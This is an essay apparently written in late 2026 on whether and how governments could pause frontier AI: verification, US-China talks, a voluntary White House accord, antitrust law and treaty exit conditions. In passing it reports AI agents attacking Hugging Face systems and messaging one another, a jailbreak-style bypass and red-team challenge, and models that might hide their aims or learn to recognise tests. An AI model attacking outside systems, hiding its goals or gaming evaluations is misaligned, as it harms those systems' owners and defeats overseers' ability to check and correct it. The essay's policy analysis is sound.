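Inspectors could verify a complete halt more easily than a slowdown. They can tell from a visit and an electricity meter that a data centre is idle. If it is running, they have to find out, without seeing trade secrets, whether the company is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

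| What a rival needs to know | What exists | What is missing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are, and where | Sales records, shipment tracking and satellite images | A register that includes Chinese-made and rented chips | Months, if governments cooperate |
| Whether a data centre is idle | Site visits and electricity readings | Permission for foreign inspectors to enter | As long as the negotiations take |
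| Whether a working data centre keeps to a limit | Company records, which the company could falsify | Hardware that limits or reports the chips' work | About a year for expiring licences, several years for sealed hardware |
| Whether models are improving in other ways | Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Evaluators whom both governments trust | As long as the negotiations take |

The hardware times are Al Ramiah and colleagues' estimates for their pause button and are probably optimistic. Governments could therefore verify a blunt halt fairly soon after agreeing to admit inspectors, but would need at least another year before they could verify a slowdown that left ordinary AI services running.

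### From the "Cold War playbook" to Shenzhen

The Chinese government first responded to the American companies' calls for a slowdown by dismissing them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reported on 14 September. Amodei's September essay had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Alongside that warning, a call to slow down understandably sounds like a call for China to stay behind.

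The two governments were nevertheless preparing to talk. On 20 September in Manhattan, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents through a shared system, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry later said the AI part of that month's trade talks was the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

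Xi then visited Washington for a three-day summit. The two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

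The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government still called it AI in its own statement (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is trivial, but a treaty on superintelligence would need both countries to mean the same thing by the word.

Neither government explained which incidents would qualify for the incident channel, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. In July, OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If American agents attacked a Chinese hospital in the same way, a quick message might stop Chinese officials from treating it as an act of war, but only if American officials already knew what had happened.

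Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed on that hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they had been negotiating over tests for almost five years by then, so the hotline is a poor guide to how fast an AI agreement could follow.

The American side soon set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China sounded more positive than it had two weeks earlier, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

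*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would help with verification later, since each side would need to accept the other's test results. A week later, the November talks had still not taken place, and there was no public account of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

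Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that both men wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). It isn't clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

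The most definite result was the leaders' agreement, as Bessent reported it, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent said once that the new promise covered "any military decisions" and once that it covered major operations, and he did not explain how either country would check it. It is also an easier promise to keep than a halt, because neither country has to give up a more capable model.

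### The White House accord

While the United States was agreeing to talk to China, it asked its own companies to police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September.

| Layer | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems |
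| Internal checks | Have a separate team confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive all these reports and make sure staff fix the problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open whether the measures will become law, but for now it creates no legal duty. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, according to Basu.

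A company could keep every promise in the accord and still race its rivals. If an auditor found a serious flaw during a training run, the company would have to fix it but could keep training in the meantime. The audits also do little to build trust between rivals. Their reports go to the company's own directors, so OpenAI would not learn from them whether Anthropic had slowed down.

A "morally binding" promise also depends on the people who make it. Jensen Huang signed the accord for Nvidia and resigned as its chief executive in November. His successor did not sign it but may well honour it.

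By early December 2026, the governments and companies had agreed on the following.

| Subject | Agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| US-China talks | A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Whether it will ever discuss limits on development |
| Incidents | A channel for warnings | What counts as an incident, and what happens after a warning |
| Military AI | Human involvement in decisions, according to Bessent | The exact scope, and how to check it |
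| Safeguards | That some minimum should exist, according to Trump | What the minimum is |
| American companies | Voluntary controls and audits | Legal duties, penalties and any limit on speed |

The United States and China had not agreed to limit training, to count each other's chips or to admit inspectors. Using the figures from the stag hunt, each country would have to come away from the talks at least two-thirds sure that the other would slow down before it did so itself. The talks had given neither country a way to check whether the other had slowed down.

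### Would an agreement between companies be legal?

American companies could try to slow down together without waiting for China, but doing so might break antitrust law, and safety is a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers who had agreed not to compete on price argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

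Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to delay a technology. In 1969 the largest American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of agreeing to hold back equipment for reducing pollution. They had described their arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem.

The law allows each company to pause alone, as Anthropic did, and allows companies to jointly ask Congress for limits that bind them all. Sharing information about security flaws is usually fairly safe legally, but a promise among rivals not to start a large training run before July is much riskier. Even Irving's idea of stopping publicly on condition that others follow could look like an invitation to collude, depending on how the company worded the offer.

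Trump's approval would not remove the antitrust risk. Customers and state governments can also sue, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. A later administration could take a different view, and European competition law would still apply to companies that sell in Europe.

Congress could solve most of the antitrust problem by passing a narrow exemption. This could cover, for example, temporary training limits that a government agency had approved and published, as long as companies made no agreement on prices or customers. Congress could also impose the limits itself, so that companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal. Either option would take one act of Congress and would not need China's agreement, so antitrust law is a real obstacle but not a good reason to wait.

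### Countries outside the two powers

Other countries could help or undermine a halt. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories use them to make most of the world's AI chips. If these suppliers cooperated, a country that broke an agreement would struggle to expand its supply of AI chips. But a developer might move its training to a country that had not joined the agreement and already had enough chips.

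Most of these countries have no frontier company, which gives them a reason to support a halt. But they might fear that a halt would leave them permanently dependent on American or Chinese models.

Other countries have no seat in the US-China dialogue, and the United States has asked the G20, a forum of large economies, not to govern AI, according to Stan. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The other leaders attending can't make the United States, as host, discuss a halt.

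Neutral countries could supply inspectors whom both powers trust more than they trust each other. In 1962, eight neutral countries, including Sweden, India and Brazil, proposed an international commission of scientists to check for nuclear tests. The commission would study suspicious tremors and could ask to visit the site. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the proposal as a basis for talks, then disagreed over whether a suspected country would have to let the scientists in.

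## What a pause would be used for, and how it would end

On the day he announced his bill to ban superintelligence, Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another in July, including "Sacrifice final now" (Sanders, *Pause AI Development NOW*, 2026). Patel, who had written about the incident, objected that pausing at once would make an AI takeover more likely, and asked, "Pause to do what?" (Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026).

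Patel would support a pause to make sure the AI systems about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. Today's models may be too weak to align their successors, and nobody could train better ones during a pause. Patel also doubted that a worldwide pause would last, and warned that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during it.

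Sanders's bill gives the pause a purpose, since it would last until a new agency had set safety rules. But the agency could write rules within a year even if no one had learned how to align a superintelligence, so the bill doesn't really answer Patel.

### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei asked the same question about the 2023 letter. Models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so researchers had few examples of dangerous behavior to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he expects an extra year or two of safety research to achieve a lot.

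He offers this as a reason to slow down, but it supports a pause almost as well, because either would give researchers more time before models become dangerous. The main difference is that researchers would keep getting new models to study during a slowdown, but would have only the existing ones during a pause.

Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks researchers need many years to be highly confident that a superintelligence is aligned, even if AI speeds up their work. American companies don't have a lead of many years over China, so he concludes that making the risk very small would probably require an international agreement.

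They disagree mainly about how fast research reduces the risk. The table starts from an invented 20% chance of catastrophe and assumes that research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk after two years | Time until the risk falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 28 years |
| 50% | 5% | 4.3 years |
| 80% | 0.8% | 1.9 years |

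A two-year pause would make the risk very small only if research removed about four-fifths of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also depends on this rate, which no one has measured.

Developers can use a delay to fix known faults. Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass found in June, and used its autumn delay to fix security problems. But it's hard to say how much these repairs reduced the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody learned from either of them what a model's aims were.

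Repairs can also look better than they are. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test of a system meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking it and got many harmful answers, but no tester succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

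Governments could try to measure the rate of safety progress before relying on it. For example, researchers could work on one model for three months while outside evaluators tested it on problems the researchers had never seen. A large fall in misbehaviour would support Amodei's optimism, provided the model hadn't simply learned to recognise tests.

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is a November interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked, though developers would still have to find out which. Christiano says companies hope that AI will solve the alignment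 problem during the intelligence explosion.

He wants a pause for a narrower purpose. The companies would pause progress on methods until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence midway through the intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. This is probably the best answer to "Pause to do what?" because the pause would have a fairly clear end, which a company could test by hiring attackers and seeing whether they get in.

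Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause lasting decades. Researchers could use it to work on alignment or to make people more intelligent, or governments could strengthen the pause so that it lasted indefinitely. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that genetically engineered geniuses could help. If that means editing embryos, scientists would first have to perfect a technique that no country explicitly permits, and the children would then need at least twenty years to grow up.

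Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues more generally in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) that safety research takes time even if AI does most of it. He thinks people who accept that survival might require restraint, but oppose restraint anyway, are in effect saying that if it does, "our plan is to die". This is a good argument for being able to pause, but it doesn't settle whether to pause now, and Patel already agrees that a pause might be important at some point.

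### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

During a pause, companies may collect chips and improve their methods without using them to train a frontier model. People call this unused potential an overhang, and worry that companies would use all of it as soon as the pause ended.

A simplified example shows when the worry is justified. If, without a pause, the computing power available for one training run grew fourfold each year and better methods made each operation three times as productive each year, then after two years developers could train with 4² × 3², or 144, times as much effective computing power as today. Now suppose governments ban large training runs for those two years.

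| What continues during the ban | Jump when the ban ends | Delay in reaching 144 times today's level |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking and research on methods | 144 times | None |
| Chipmaking only | 16 times | About 11 months |
| Research on methods only | 9 times | About 13 months |
| Neither | None | 24 months |

If chipmaking and research both continue during the ban, developers catch up as soon as it ends. Researchers would have had two years to study existing models but would never have seen the intermediate models, which would have been more like the dangerous ones. Carlsmith also worries that society wouldn't have adapted to such sudden progress. Patel could then be right that a pause raises the risk, although two extra years of safety research might still outweigh the harm.

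Limiting chip production as well would reduce the jump from 144-fold to 9-fold and preserve more than half of the delay. Governments could do this fairly easily because so few factories make the chips. To prevent the jump entirely, they would also have to stop research into better algorithms, which Carlsmith points out is much harder to monitor.

The real jump would probably be smaller, because researchers need large experiments to learn whether a new method works at scale, and companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training. If investors abandoned AI altogether, as wolajacy expects, there might be little unused potential left.

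Governments could also lift the ban gradually. If the supply of chips had grown sixteenfold, doubling the permitted size of a training run every six months would spread the increase over two years, and evaluators could examine new models at each step. But someone would have to keep enforcing the limit for those two years, which might be impossible if the pause had collapsed because a country left.

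### Why treaties rarely say when they have succeeded

Carlsmith calls stopping development "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". An international body would find it harder to approve development than to stop it, because its evaluators might need to see the methods that rival countries most want to hide. Governments could agree to stop first and settle the approval process later, but if developers started getting around the halt, they would need that process quickly.

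Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, imagines a process in which China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power used to train a model. They raise the cap when they meet a condition for relaxing it, and raising it far enough effectively ends the agreement. The cap alone wouldn't halt progress, since developers could still use better data and methods below it.

Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None stated precise conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly covered countries that wanted to leave before then.

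The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but either the United States or the Soviet Union could leave if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members still don't recognise its withdrawal. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, any member could eventually end the limits on warships for everyone by giving two years' notice, without a reason, and Japan gave notice in 1934.

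Many of these treaties did not need a description of success because their members wanted the limits to last. Hardly anyone wants biological weapons to become legal again, for example. But governments considering limits on AI would expect large benefits from eventually lifting them, and might refuse to join unless they knew how that would happen.

### Four tests for a way out

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a pause by four tests, in order of importance: accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. An accurate condition is met only when developers can continue safely, even though companies will try hard to meet it and opponents of AI may try to block it. Sovereignty means that the agreement leaves a government some way out if it changes its mind. A condition is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. It also helps if a similar condition has worked before.

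| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
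| A condition that members write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Under general international treaty law, an agreement that set no condition for ending the pause could still end if every member consented. But any one government could keep it in force indefinitely by refusing.

A fixed time limit is simple, but developers who expected it to expire could prepare to restart at full speed. The Soviet Union made similar preparations before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961. Lobbyists would also know exactly when to put pressure on governments.

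Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is stricter, requiring 12 months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters. These terms would prevent a country from collecting chips under the treaty and using them as soon as it left, but governments would be more reluctant to join.

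Finke rates an absence of incidents as easy for members to verify, which seems too generous. Even OpenAI didn't immediately recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Finke himself warns that someone could stage an incident to keep the limits in place. A few incident-free years under strict limits would also be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

A global AI project would let governments replace competing companies with one closely watched developer. Scher and colleagues make such a project one of their conditions for ending a halt, along with scientific consensus that alignment methods work and strong controls on misuse. If the project needed a particular country, that country could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

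Preparedness includes safety research as well as society's ability to cope with unemployment or cyberattacks. A council of experts could judge preparedness, but governments would have to decide what to ask the council. Governments might ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Finke words this test backwards, so that the agreement would end if it makes extinction substantially less likely. Governments should instead end the agreement when it no longer makes extinction substantially less likely.

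A council might find it easier to judge progress on a published list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The list might require a capable model that resists every attack in an open challenge, or one whose answers researchers can fully explain from its internal workings. Finke doesn't consider any of these achievements sufficient on its own. Like an exam, a list might also lead companies to solve the chosen problems and neglect dangers nobody had thought to include.

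Because nobody can yet write a good condition, Finke recommends starting with a five-year agreement and writing the conditions while it is in force. A new organisation would propose the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Governments handled the ozone layer in a similar way, agreeing to study the problem in 1985 and setting limits in 1987, but the AI limits would apply from the start.

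This is sensible, but it gives a government that wants to restart a reason to reject every proposed condition. If that government also refuses an extension, the agreement ends whether or not AI has become safer. Finke suggests approval from a chosen group of members could be enough, which would stop a small country from blocking the conditions. This wouldn't help much if the United States or China were blocking them.

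### Testing consensus and public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition only after "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". Together, these conditions are a fairly accurate test of when to lift it. Scientists can judge whether a system is likely to escape control, and the public can decide whether to accept the remaining risk and the upheaval that a safe superintelligence might still cause. However, AI companies employ many of the scientists best qualified to judge, and could spend heavily on persuading the public.

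The wording isn't verifiable, because it doesn't specify who counts as a scientist, how many must agree or what question to put to voters. If "broad" meant 90% agreement, and 15% of scientists opposed superintelligence under any circumstances, no amount of safety research could meet that threshold. A polling requirement would be too easy to meet, since a government could probably get the result it wanted by choosing how to word the question, as the gap between the CBS and Quinnipiac polls suggests.

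The conditions also leave governments little sovereignty if one country has to wait for the consent of every other country's public. The closest precedent, heritable genome editing, is discouraging because the summit organisers dropped their demand for broad societal consensus within three years.

Negotiators could correct some of these faults by making the conditions more specific. For example, the United States and China could each appoint 20 scientists to a panel. The training limit would rise by one step if at least 30 of the 40 judged that the step added less than an agreed amount of risk, and if citizens' assemblies in both countries had accepted that amount. Neither country's appointees could raise the limit on their own. But either country could appoint people who would always refuse, so even a precise rule would depend on both governments wanting to find out how much risk the step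 added.

### Would anyone lift it?

Among other harms, Bostrom fears in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the restrictions of a badly made pause could become entrenched. This has happened with other technologies. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. None ever restarted, and the country closed its last plants in 2023. In 2014, the United States stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, but it resumed in 2017 once officials had written rules for reviewing them.

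An AI pause could easily become permanent, as the German one did. Nobody can prove that a superintelligence is safe, and a system that hid its aims might pass every test. A government that demanded proof could therefore keep extending the pause. A large overhang would make lifting the pause more frightening. Workers who feared for their jobs would also have good reason to oppose a restart, however safe the technology had become.

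Grace thinks AI development is unlikely to stay paused for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable, though she adds that she may be missing something. A long pause would also be hard to enforce. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^22 after ten years. The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could then train it in about 12 days. A permanent halt would therefore require permanent control over research as well as chips, which governments would find increasingly intrusive and expensive.

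But if a halt ended only because somebody had evaded it, the least cautious developer might be the first to restart. Grace's argument also assumes that people who want AI back can get the rules changed. Under the draft treaty, the United States or China could keep the limits in place even if every other country wanted to lift them. The pause could then last for decades even if people still remembered how valuable AI was.

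Finke's agreement expires unless its members act, so it is much less likely to become permanent, but it might also end too soon. Negotiators could instead let the training limit rise slowly each year unless members voted to hold it. If members failed to agree, development would resume gradually, and evaluators would have time to examine each new generation of models.
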